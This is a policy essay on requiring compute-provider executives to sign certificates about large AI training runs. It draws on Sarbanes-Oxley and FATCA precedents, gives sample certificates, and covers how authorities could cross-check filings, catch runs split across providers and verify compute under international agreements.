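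Limiting the duty to very large customers is still the best protection for everyone else. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. The same amount of 16-bit work takes about 28 million GB200-hours, and later chips will need fewer. If legislators never raised the threshold, a certificate meant for a few frontier developers would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses too.

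## Wording and signing the certificate

The wording of a provider certificate has to separate what the provider knows from what the customer told it, because the officer who signs vouches partly for the customer as well as for the provider. The customer may refuse to answer the officer's questions, and the officer usually may not open its files. An officer who signs a company's financial statements, by contrast, vouches for that company's own conduct and can order its staff to answer. No law prescribes wording for provider certificates yet, but two US laws already require comparable certificates, one for companies' financial statements and one for foreign bank accounts.

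### Certifying a fact, a measurement or a process

Legislators could ask the officer to certify that no customer exceeded the threshold. This is what a regulator most wants to know, and it would force an officer who knew of a large undeclared run to report it or lie. But whether the statement is true depends on what customers did. The developer that rented 20,000 H100s for 120 days could have used up to about twice the 10²⁶ threshold, so the officer cannot know whether it exceeded the threshold. A careful officer would refuse to sign, while a careless one might sign a false statement. Adding "to the best of my knowledge" would protect the officer, but the officer could then sign truthfully without anyone having checked.

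It is easier to certify a measurement, namely that the capacity supplied to this customer could have performed at most a stated number of operations. The provider can support this figure from its own records, and having to certify it deters the provider from leaving out chips or accounts. The figure would be false if staff overlooked an account or used the peak speed of the wrong chip. It would be useless if it were far too high, since an officer could truthfully certify that 20,000 H100s performed at most 10³⁰ operations in 120 days. A statute should therefore prescribe the calculation, including the number format and the period.

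An officer could also certify a process by stating that the provider ran certain checks and disclosed every exception. The statement is false if staff skipped checks or hid awkward results, which deters them from doing either. It assures little if the checks are weak, which was the problem with the annual certification that Commerce proposed in 2024. The promise to disclose exceptions matters most because it requires the officer to list the checks that failed.

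One certificate can combine all three. The officer would certify a measurement of capacity and a process for checking identity and workloads. The officer would also certify a fact about the threshold, but only if the measurement were enough to establish it, for example if the developer had rented its 20,000 chips for only 29 days.

### What the officer has to know

Suppose a customer declares that it is using its chips for inference. A network engineer at the provider later notices traffic that looks like training and records it in a support ticket. Nobody tells the officer, who then certifies that the usage data matched the declaration.

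If the law punishes only officers who actually know that a certificate is false, the officer has done nothing wrong. This standard deters outright lies, but it gives officers a reason to learn as little as possible, and the engineer's manager may discourage such tickets in future.

A "reason to know" standard depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the available facts. The ticket might be enough, depending on whether the law attributes the engineer's knowledge to the officer. The standard would encourage officers to follow up on warning signs, but it would also encourage providers to collect fewer readings, because a company without a workload classifier never has to explain an alarm from one. A law using this standard should therefore specify the data that providers must collect.

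A government can also give companies reason to know by publishing warning signs. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, now rescinded, added a "red flag" for providers that rented out computing to help train a model with export-controlled weights for a company based outside a list of favored countries. A provider that had read the warning could hardly argue later that it had no reason to be suspicious of such a customer.

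A duty of reasonable inquiry requires the officer to investigate before signing. The officer would have had to ask the network team about unusual traffic, and the engineer would have had to answer. But an officer may stop as soon as the required steps are complete, and if the law leaves those steps vague, companies will argue about how much is enough. BIS's November 2026 rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, which by itself could mean a registry search or a month of investigation.

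A provider certificate probably needs to rest on a defined inquiry and a duty to investigate anything suspicious it turns up. Criminal penalties could then apply only to officers who knew a statement was false, while officers who did not make the inquiry could face civil penalties.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. Both must state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission.

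The executives also certify the company's internal controls. They state that they are responsible for the controls, designed them so that colleagues would bring them important information, and tested them within the 90 days before the report. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. An executive can still claim not to have known about a problem, but will have certified controls meant to keep executives informed.

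Section 906 requires a second statement, that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the officer signs willfully. Prosecutors must prove knowledge even for the lower penalty, which can be difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. Five former finance chiefs testified against him, but his lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

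The penalty in another part of the act depends less on what the executive knew. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and finance chief must repay their bonuses and stock profits from the 12 months after it first published the figures. The act does not explicitly require the misconduct to be their own. A law on provider certificates could similarly make the officer forfeit a year's bonus if employees had falsified the records. An officer who did not know about the falsification would then lose the bonus but would not risk prison.

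Some evidence suggests that executives changed their behavior. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after 2002 but did more to reach profit targets through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The act also tightened auditing, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the certificates alone. Developers might adapt similarly, for example by moving a large training run from a provider that must certify it to their own machines.

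Sarbanes-Oxley is a good model for statements about the provider's own billing and controls but a poor one for statements about the customer's training, because it relies on a signer who runs the company in question and on outside auditors who can examine its books.

### FATCA

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 is a closer precedent, because a bank's officer certifies how the bank checked its customers. The act requires foreign banks and other financial institutions to identify and report accounts held by US taxpayers, generally if the balance exceeds $50,000. An institution that does not take part can lose 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States.

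Each participating institution names a responsible officer. According to the IRS's *FATCA responsible officer certifications of compliance*, the officer sets up a compliance program, reviews it in each certification period and considers the findings before certifying. The period normally lasts three years. On the form reproduced in the IRS's *Periodic Certification*, the officer certifies that the program is in effect and answers questions about particular failures, such as whether the institution "deliberately or systematically" failed to report US accounts. Evasion by employees and errors caused by inadequate controls are each a "material failure", but an isolated clerical error is not. If the institution has not corrected a material failure, the officer must file a qualified certificate that describes the failure and the plan to fix it.

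The officer also had to make a one-time certification about accounts that existed when the bank joined. In it, the officer stated, after a "reasonable inquiry", that the bank had no practice of helping customers avoid the law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines this inquiry as a review of the bank's procedures plus written questions, such as emails, that the staff who open and manage accounts must answer. The forbidden practices include suggesting that customers split their accounts or manipulate balances to stay below a threshold. A provider's officer could similarly ask the sales staff whether anyone has advised a customer to divide a training run among several accounts.

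An example in the same regulation shows how a bank's records can limit what it has to check. An American investor holds $45,000 of common stock, $35,000 of preferred stock and $15,000 of debt, all issued by one institution. The institution's computer system links the two kinds of stock through the investor's tax number, so the institution must add them together, and the total exceeds the $50,000 limit for an exemption. The system does not link the debt, so the debt counts separately and qualifies for the exemption. A similar rule would give a compute provider a reason not to connect a customer's accounts. The certificate should therefore cover every account that a reasonable search by owner and source of payment would link.

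FATCA relies heavily on what customers say about themselves. A person opening an account usually signs a self-certification of tax residence, and the bank checks whether it is plausible given identity documents and other information on file. The bank may then rely on the certification unless it knows, or has reason to know, that the certification is wrong. For older accounts above $1 million, banks generally also had to ask the employee who managed the account.

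### How governments dealt with bank secrecy

Privacy laws in many countries prevented banks from sending account details to the IRS, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with other governments. *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022), a report by the IRS's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes these agreements. Under a Model 1 agreement, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS. Under Model 2, the bank reports directly to the IRS, on its government's instructions. By June 2020 there were 99 Model 1 and 14 Model 2 agreements.

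A Model 1 agreement for computing could let a French provider report to a French authority, which would share agreed details with the US government. But the agreements that solved the secrecy problem for banks also removed the American signature requirement in most participating countries, because banks in Model 1 countries generally do not have to send the IRS the officer's periodic certificate. An agreement on computing would have to specify who signs and which government can punish a false statement.

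### Whether FATCA changed behavior

TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026) counts about 120,000 financial institutions that filed reports for 2023. From 2014 to 2022, US payers withheld more than $4 billion from institutions that did not participate.

After FATCA took effect, investment from tax havens in US shares fell by an estimated $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion on average, which is consistent with fewer Americans routing their money through those countries. But more Americans gave up their citizenship, and investment grew in assets that banks do not report, such as homes and art. De Simone and Stomberg also discuss ways around the reporting in *Has FATCA succeeded in reducing tax evasion through foreign accounts?* (2023).

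The IRS used the information much less than Congress had expected. Many early reports had missing or invalid taxpayer numbers, so the IRS could not match them to tax returns. By 2024 it had spent almost $683 million on FATCA. In one campaign, aimed at people with very large foreign accounts, it flagged 1,609 taxpayers who seemed not to have filed the required form. It removed 447 because of problems with the data and 757 who had complied, then examined 12 of the remaining 405. TIGTA also found that the IRS does not measure whether FATCA improves compliance, and the IRS rejected a recommendation to start.

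This evidence does not separate the effect of the officer's signature from the effects of the reports and the 30% penalty. The penalty was probably the main reason banks joined, because they needed payments from the United States. The US government could have similar influence over foreign compute providers through their access to American chips.

A bank also has an easier task than a provider because it knows the exact balance of an account, while a provider may know only the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. Tax residence usually lasts for years and leaves documents, but a training run can end before the certificate is due. A computing scheme would be easier to run in one respect, because perhaps a few dozen large providers would file and the authority could read every certificate.

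### Relying on the customer and on colleagues

For some items, such as the size of a particular training run, the provider may have only the customer's declaration. The provider's officer should be able to quote it without vouching for it, unless the provider knows or has reason to know that it is wrong. The declaration would need to state the number of operations in the largest run, the number formats, and whether other companies' chips were used. An officer of the customer should sign the declaration and face a penalty for lying.

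The provider should still compare the declaration with the chip-hours it billed, and the officer should ask about any large gap before signing.

FATCA has a looser standard for an institution that takes over certification for another partway through a period. The new institution may rely on the other's written certification unless it knows that the document is unreliable or incorrect. This would be a bad rule for resellers of computing, since a provider that earns money from a reseller has little reason to find out whether the reseller's certification is wrong.

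The officer also has to rely on colleagues. Executives who sign under Sarbanes-Oxley often have division heads sign internal certificates first. At a compute provider, the head of billing could certify the chip-hours, the head of data-center operations the chip count, and the account manager what the customer said about its plans. These sub-certifications are useful if they contain specific statements that someone can check. If managers sign only "I am aware of no problems", the officer can hold them responsible later but learns very little from them.

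### Safe harbors and over-reporting

A safe harbor would protect an officer who completed the required inquiry and disclosed the exceptions, even if the customer turned out to have lied. Without one, careful people might refuse to sign and leave the job to someone less careful. The protection should not cover statements the officer knew were false, and the company should still have to correct errors. The law could also protect providers from customer lawsuits over required disclosures, as US law already does for banks that report suspicious transactions.

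Providers would then tend to take only the steps the safe harbor required. The authority would have to update those steps as customers learned to evade them.

Heavy penalties can also produce too many reports. If the law punishes an officer for missing a large training run but not for filing a needless report, the officer is safest reporting every large customer. Banks, casinos, money transmitters and other US businesses under a similar duty filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) showed that excessive fines for failing to report can lead banks to file so many reports that the authorities struggle to identify the important cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 large rentals with 20 reportable runs, only 2% of reports would be correct if every rental were reported, a far lower share than with an imperfect classifier.

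Providers have less scope to report customers defensively when a formula based on fixed figures from billing records determines whom they report. When a provider reports a customer on suspicion, the law could require it to give its reasons and include the customer's explanation.

### A certificate for the 20,000-chip customer

This sample is illustrative, and no law prescribes its form. In this example, the developer rented the chips from March 1 to June 28, 2026, and declared one large training run. The sample includes an invented gap in the monitoring data to show how an officer would disclose an exception.

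| Clause | Record behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. I am the chief operating officer of [provider]. I made the inquiries listed in the annex before signing. | Board resolution giving the officer authority over the records; written questions to staff and their answers |
| 2. The customer is [name], and its ultimate parent is [name]. We did not verify whether anyone else used the capacity. | Identity file, company registries, ownership documents |
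| 3. We supplied 20,000 H100 chips for 120 days, or 57.6 million chip-hours. This includes every account that our search linked to the customer. | Invoices, chip inventory, results of the search by owner and source of payment |
| 4. At the manufacturer's peak speeds, these chips could have performed at most 2.05 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4.1 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit. | Manufacturer's specifications and the calculation the law prescribes |
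| 5. We estimate 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, assuming 40% utilization. We did not measure utilization. | The calculation, with the source of the 40% assumption |
| 6. The customer declared that its largest training run took 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations. We have not seen its code or data and do not vouch for this figure. | Declaration signed by an officer of the customer |
| 7. Power and network readings were consistent with training. We have no network readings for May 4–6. | Monitoring logs and a report on the equipment fault |
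| 8. We cannot rule out a training run above 10²⁶ operations. | The ceiling in clause 4 |
| 9. I know of nothing else that would make this certificate misleading, and we will correct any error within 15 days of discovering it. | Sub-certifications from billing, operations, network and sales staff |

Only clause 9 is limited to what the officer knows. The officer states the chip-hours and the ceiling without that limit, because the provider can establish them from its own records. Applying "to the best of my knowledge" to the whole certificate would weaken figures the provider can guarantee.

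A certificate about one customer does not show whether the provider left out another. The provider should therefore also file a signed list of every customer whose ceiling exceeded the threshold, and certify that the list is complete. A provider with no such customers would file a statement saying so.

### A certificate for a colocation operator

A landlord has less to certify. This sample assumes that the same developer owns its 20,000 chips and runs them in a leased 50-megawatt hall.

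| Clause | Record behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. [Tenant] leased Hall 2 throughout the period from March 1 to June 28, 2026. | Lease and company registry entry |
| 2. The hall can supply 50 megawatts to computing equipment. The tenant's equipment used 57,600 megawatt-hours, an average of 20 megawatts. | Electrical plans and meter readings |
| 3. One high-capacity cable connects the hall to another building, at [address]. | Records of cable installations |
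| 4. The tenant stated that it had installed 20,000 H100 chips. We have not counted them. | Equipment list signed by the tenant |
| 5. We do not know what the tenant computed and give no estimate of operations. | None, because the operator keeps no such record |

If the lease allowed an inspection, the operator could replace the second sentence of clause 4 with the date and result of its own count, and add a ceiling on operations.

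### Who should sign

The Treasury said in the Federal Register (2019) that a FATCA certificate should come from the person "in the best position to know" whether the company is complying. At a compute provider, no single employee knows everything in the certificate. The finance chief has the billing records, the head of operations knows which chips are in the racks, and the compliance staff have the identity files. Salespeople know the customer best, but they may earn a commission on the contract.

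The chief operating officer of the cloud business is probably the best signer at a large company, because that person can demand records from all the departments involved and turn down a customer. At a start-up, the best signer would usually be the chief executive. A compliance manager several levels down might understand the rules better but could have trouble stopping a billion-dollar contract.

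The finance chief should also sign for the chip-hours, because they determine revenue. At $2 an hour, 57.6 million chip-hours bring in about $115 million. A provider that left half of them off the certificate would have nearly $58 million of unexplained revenue. If the provider is a public company, its finance chief already certifies that revenue under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### When the officer cannot sign

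Officers need a lawful alternative to signing something they doubt. The IRS form lets a responsible officer select "I am unable to complete a periodic certification at this time" and give a reason. Failing to certify on time is still an "event of default", which the IRS normally gives the institution 45 days to correct. According to JD Supra, the IRS may eventually end the institution's registration and remove it from the public list of participants, which exposes it to the 30% withholding.

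The consequence of a problem with a provider certificate should depend on who caused it. If the provider lost its invoices or never counted its chips, the authority could set a deadline and send an auditor. If the customer refused to explain its usage, the officer should be able to file a qualified certificate that lists the unanswered questions. The authority should then question the customer and, if necessary, order the provider to suspend the service.

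An officer who knows that a customer crossed the threshold should have to disclose it. The law should also protect officers from dismissal for refusing to sign, because otherwise the company could replace them with someone more willing.

The authority then has to read what it receives and respond. The IRS warns that it has not necessarily accepted a FATCA certificate that its system lists as submitted. A provider that discloses a gap and hears nothing may reasonably assume the gap is acceptable, so the law should set a deadline for the authority to reply to a qualified certificate.

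## Checking certificates against each other, across companies and countries

An authority that receives a provider's certificate can compare it with the developer's own declaration, other providers' certificates and records of chip sales. A developer trying to hide a training run would then need several companies to file matching false statements. No country is known to have such a system for AI training. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes part of one for the United States. Cloud providers would report each large customer's total operations to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year and support the reports with billing and usage records.

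### Matching the provider's figures with the developer's

Suppose the developer that rented 20,000 H100s from March 1 to June 28, 2026, also has to file a declaration listing every supplier, the chip-hours it bought from each, and the number of operations in each large training run. The authority first matches the names, because the provider may have signed its contract with one of the developer's subsidiaries. It then compares the chip-hours, which should agree closely because both companies have the same invoices. If the provider certified 57.6 million chip-hours and the developer declared 40 million, the missing 17.6 million would equal about 6,100 chips running for all 120 days. The authority can find this gap without knowing the chips' utilization.

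Comparing operations is less conclusive because the result depends on how efficiently the chips ran. The authority would need utilization readings or job logs to rule out undeclared work.

Whoever checks the certificates also has to look for companies that filed nothing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest software that compares chip exporters' reports on their customer checks with export licences and shipment records, and flags any large customer without a report. Similar software could flag a cloud company that had bought 10,000 chips but never filed a certificate.

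| Mismatch | Possible innocent explanation | What the authority could request |
|---|---|---|
| The provider certifies more chip-hours than the developer declares | The provider counts reserved chips, and the developer counts only chips in use | Invoices and both companies' counting rules |
| The declared training accounts for only part of the chip-hours | Idle chips, failed runs or work other than training | Job logs and utilization readings |
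| A provider names a customer that filed no declaration | The customer resells the capacity | The names of its own customers |
| A company bought thousands of chips but filed no certificate | It has not installed them yet | An inventory and a site visit |

Most mismatches will probably have ordinary causes, so the authority needs responses short of a full penalty. Baker and colleagues list several in order of severity. An inspecting body could ask for clarification, investigate a particular point, demand a more intrusive check on part of the system, have a cluster paused temporarily, or impose a partial penalty.

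If the authority visits the data center, inspectors can compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the provider's inventory. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a company can stage such a visit. They describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. It alleges that smugglers shipped servers to China and put non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in their place. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want the company to submit its representatives' credentials in advance. On arrival, inspectors would check these credentials against the people present and make sure the machines work.

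Even an honest inspector who visits in August cannot establish how many chips were in the building in March, and can only test the inventory records behind the certificate. Visits are also expensive, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited private auditors do much of the work, but the United States has no accreditation system for them yet.

### When a developer uses two providers

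The developer in the example also rents 8,000 H100s from a second provider for the same 120 days.

| | First provider | Second provider | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 20,000 | 8,000 | 28,000 |
| Chip-hours | 57.6 million | 23.0 million | 80.6 million |
| 16-bit operations at 40% utilization | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit ceiling | 2.05 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
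| 8-bit ceiling | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |

If both providers measured 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, each could truthfully certify fewer than 10²⁶ operations on its own chips, even though the total exceeds 10²⁶. Whether the developer crossed a threshold for a single training run depends on whether both sets of chips trained the same model, which the providers may not know.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls deliberate splitting of this kind "compute structuring", after the banking offence of dividing up cash transactions. But companies also use several suppliers for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic, for example, has contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The authority therefore can't treat a second provider as evidence of evasion, and it needs a way to add up the computing power a customer uses across providers.

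A rule based on ceilings would work better here than one based on estimates. In 8-bit arithmetic, both ceilings exceed 10²⁶, so both providers would have to name the customer. To stay off every provider's list, the developer would have to split the 28,000 chips among six companies, renting no more than about 4,870 from each. But if the law prescribed 16-bit arithmetic, the second provider's ceiling would fall below the threshold, and its certificate would not include the customer.

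Before the authority can add the shares, it has to recognize that both certificates concern the same developer. Every certificate could identify the customer's ultimate parent by a common code. Financial regulators already use one, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, so this would cost little. But the code would not link two shell companies if nobody had found their common owner, or reveal that a developer had rented the second cluster through a reseller.

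The authority could then keep a central register and total the chip-hours under each code. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform on which cloud providers share information with each other, as US financial institutions do to detect fraud. A provider could learn about the second cluster early enough to question the customer, but it would also learn who its competitors' customers were and how much those customers bought. With a government register, providers would not have to see each other's data, but a spy who broke into the register could learn the computing plans of every large developer.

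Lower reporting levels would catch smaller shares. Baker and colleagues recommend a safety margin for a related problem, in which small violations of two kinds combine into a large one. They suggest setting the threshold for each kind at, for example, half the overall figure. If providers had to report at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, at least one would have to report its share of any 10²⁶-operation run split between two companies. In the example, the first provider would report its 8.2 × 10²⁵, and the authority could ask the developer about other suppliers. The second provider would still report nothing. If the developer split the work equally among three providers, each would supply about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and none would report.

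A reporting level of 10²⁵ would reveal both shares in the example and all three in the equal split. But a customer reaches that level with about $14 million of H100 time, at 40% utilization and $2 an hour. If the rule used 8-bit ceilings, providers would have to report customers that spent only $2.8 million. The authority would receive many more certificates about companies far from training a frontier model, and those companies would have to go through the identity checks.

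Providers could report the rate at which a customer can compute as well as the total. The authority would then see on March 1 that one developer had taken 28,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, the total would not pass 10²⁶ until about June 13, so the authority would have more than three months to ask questions. A rate alone would be a poor trigger because, like the capacity test in the November 2026 export rule, it doesn't reflect how long a customer keeps the chips. With frequent reports of rates, the authority would also learn of developers' expansion plans almost as soon as they were carried out.

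### Training across distant sites

A developer needs no special technology to use two providers one after the other. It can save the partly trained model and copy it to the second provider's cluster. Using both at once is harder because the chips at the two sites have to exchange results. For a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full set of updates is a terabyte. If the sites exchanged a set every second, they would need a connection of about 8,000 gigabits per second in each direction.

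Newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronized once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. At that interval, sending the terabyte would take an average of 3.5 gigabits per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents in this way. The largest of these is a fiftieth the size of the model in the example, and the methods might lose efficiency at larger scales.

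Nvidia has trained a much bigger model across two sites, though on hardware it had set up for the purpose. It first trained the 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs in one data center. It then split the job between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with roughly 1,500 GPUs in each, and kept more than 96% of the original speed. The test was still small by frontier standards. If the GPUs were H100s at 40% utilization, they would need more than two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

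Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators were outgrowing single data centers. Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect sites in different regions. Honest developers will therefore increasingly spread a training run over several data centers, possibly with different operators and in different countries.

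Certificates could help the authority connect the sites. A landlord can list the high-capacity cables that leave its building and where they go, and the landlord at the other end of each cable should list it too. A cloud provider may be able to see how much data the cluster sends and to which internet addresses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* expects this traffic to be hard to interpret unless providers share information, because developers can lengthen the gaps between exchanges and disguise the traffic. The developer should therefore have to declare whether chips elsewhere took part in the run, so that hiding the second site would require lying.

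An authority could also restrict the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into small pods with slow outside connections, so that the pods could not share training results quickly enough to train a model together. Operators would lose flexibility, and training methods that require only infrequent communication between pods would make the restriction less effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. It also suggests asking internet service providers to look for suspicious transfers, though competent evaders might avoid detection.

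Sceptics doubt that any of this can work for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Mueller's argument that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing infrastructure in general. This argument is stronger against rules that try to find every small cluster than against a rule for runs of 10²⁶ operations. Somebody has to supply the equivalent of tens of thousands of H100s for months for such a run, and the companies that sell and power the chips will have records.

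### Developers that own their data centers

Some of the largest clusters have no outside provider. Meta's Prometheus supports the company's own Muse models. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gigawatt-scale supercluster. Meta could have its head of data centers sign one certificate and its head of AI research sign another. Both would work for the same chief executive, and the company could arrange for their figures to agree.

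Two internal signatures have some value, because each officer would risk a penalty and would need the other's cooperation to lie. The authority would have to get independent evidence from outside the company. A chip seller can certify how many accelerators it delivered, and an electric utility can certify how much power it supplied. Google designs its own accelerators, so the authority would need records from the factories that make and assemble them.

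These outside records can establish capacity, but at this scale they cannot rule out a large training run. Suppose a one-gigawatt site uses GB200 chips, with about 770 megawatts going to the servers and the rest to cooling and other overheads. The site could hold roughly 510,000 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic in a little over two days, so the authority would need to know what they did for the rest of the year.

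*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes secure processors that could eventually provide that information by issuing a receipt for each job. A developer could use the receipts to prove that none of the listed jobs contributed to a training run above the threshold, and that together the jobs used the full capacity of its data centers, leaving none for a hidden run. The proof would still depend on an independent count of the chips, because a developer could leave out a building and submit a complete set of receipts for the others.

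Until such hardware exists, the authority could appoint an auditor with access to the job logs, which would be much more intrusive than a certificate based on invoices. It could also pay employees to report lies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects because of their information. Three people received a total of $83 million for reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. A large training run involves many engineers, so a company would struggle to make sure that none of them took the reward.

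### What proposed agreements ask of data-center operators

One country can total the certificates of its own companies, but a developer may rent half its chips in another. Several research groups have designed international agreements under which governments would check each other's AI development. None of these agreements is in force. Four of the designs give data-center operators quite different jobs:

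| Proposal | What happens at the data center | Main check on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Owners and users of large clusters declare what they have and how they use it | Secure chips, network and power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Operators host special verification hardware | A separate data center that all parties have checked |
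| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Operators admit inspectors and show them chips and records | Inspections, supported by satellites, energy data, customs records and other evidence |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Governments register clusters, and operators declare workloads | Inspectors on site, measurements and reruns of declared work |

The framework by Baker and colleagues comes closest to a provider certificate, because it explicitly requires declarations from cloud companies as well as developers. It covers clusters of thousands of chips and work that lasts months. But its declarations would include model weights, training data and code, which a provider normally cannot see. Special hardware would let the inspecting side test this material without being able to copy it.

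To plan for difficult conditions, Harack and colleagues at Oxford assume that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, so their checks have to cover small sites too. They also assume that future treaties might have to regulate secret military and intelligence work. A signed statement would be weak evidence in those conditions, which helps explain why their scheme relies on hardware that both sides can examine.

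Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors match chips' identifiers against the declared inventory, check a site's total capacity and examine records of large training runs. Chips might also need to keep activity logs that inspectors could read. Inspectors could visit periodically, stay on site permanently or come at short notice if suspicions arise.

The strictest of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. The register would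 list each cluster's location, connections, and chip types and serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days.

A quarterly certificate would arrive much too late under that treaty, because the 20,000-chip customer would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. Scher and colleagues therefore require continuous checks at registered sites and advance approval for any run above 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve such a run in writing. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

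None of the four appears to propose that an executive of a data-center company personally certify customers' workloads and face a penalty for lying. Wasil and colleagues use the phrase "certified chip usage", but they mean that a data center uses only approved chip models. The most important signatures in the draft treaty are the inspectors'. A provider certificate could be added to the two schemes that require operators to make declarations, to hold a named person responsible for what is declared.

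Countries would also have to count operations the same way before they could combine certificates. The same run might be below 10²⁶ operations in one country and above it in another, depending on how each country accounts for number formats and repeated calculations. Scher and colleagues address the problem of number formats by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

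### Data centers abroad

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents it to a French developer. Three governments have an interest in the training run. The United States can order the cloud company to certify its foreign sites, including those of subsidiaries the company controls, because the US government can fine the parent company at home. France can require a declaration from the developer. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building and can decide whether foreign inspectors may enter.

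Malaysia might object that the United States was regulating business on Malaysian territory, and it could forbid the subsidiary to hand over records. The company would then be unable to obey both governments. An American officer who signed the certificate would have to rely on whatever records the subsidiary could lawfully send, and disclose what was missing.

If the data center belongs to a Malaysian company, Washington has less influence over it. US export law still applies to foreign companies that handle controlled chips, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them without a foreign government's help. But Avellar and Grunewald note that criminal cases usually require extradition, and that tracking the chips through foreign companies may be impractical without access to their records and premises. The United States could make a provider certificate a condition of future chip licences. The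 company would then have a reason to sign, but the condition would not entitle American inspectors to enter the building.

Some checks on the chips' location would need less access. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner that had smuggled its chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Honest owners already replace some failed chips, about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 GPUs. The government would need a register of who owned each chip, and the host country might still object.

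A chip could also answer signals from trusted servers nearby, and the delay in its replies would put an upper limit on its distance from them. An owner can interfere with the delays, for example by using faster connections. The proposed Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. A chip that passed the check in Malaysia could still be training a model for an undeclared customer, so the authority would also need the provider's customer records.

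Overlapping duties can also produce wrong totals. If the United States, France and Malaysia each enter the run in a shared register, its 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations might be counted three times and appear as 2.5 × 10²⁶. If each expects another country to report the run, it might not appear at all. An agreement could avoid both errors by making each country responsible for reporting the training done on chips located there, with copies to the home countries of the provider and the developer. Each site would need its own identification number, so that a run spread over several countries would have one entry per site.

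### When the government controls the provider

Personal penalties deter an officer from lying only if the government is willing to enforce them. A government that is secretly breaking an agreement can tell a state-owned cloud company to certify falsely that its chips are serving ordinary users. Refusing to sign would then be more dangerous for the officer than signing. A private company may be no more independent if the government can withdraw its licence or imprison its managers.

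Comparing that certificate with the developer's declaration would not help, since the same government could dictate both. Other countries would need evidence outside its control. They could ask foreign chipmakers how many accelerators they had sold, study satellite images of cooling equipment and power lines, interview engineers and collect intelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine its own efforts to bring chips into registered sites. They think the largest data centers, with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents, would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000, but those with fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find.

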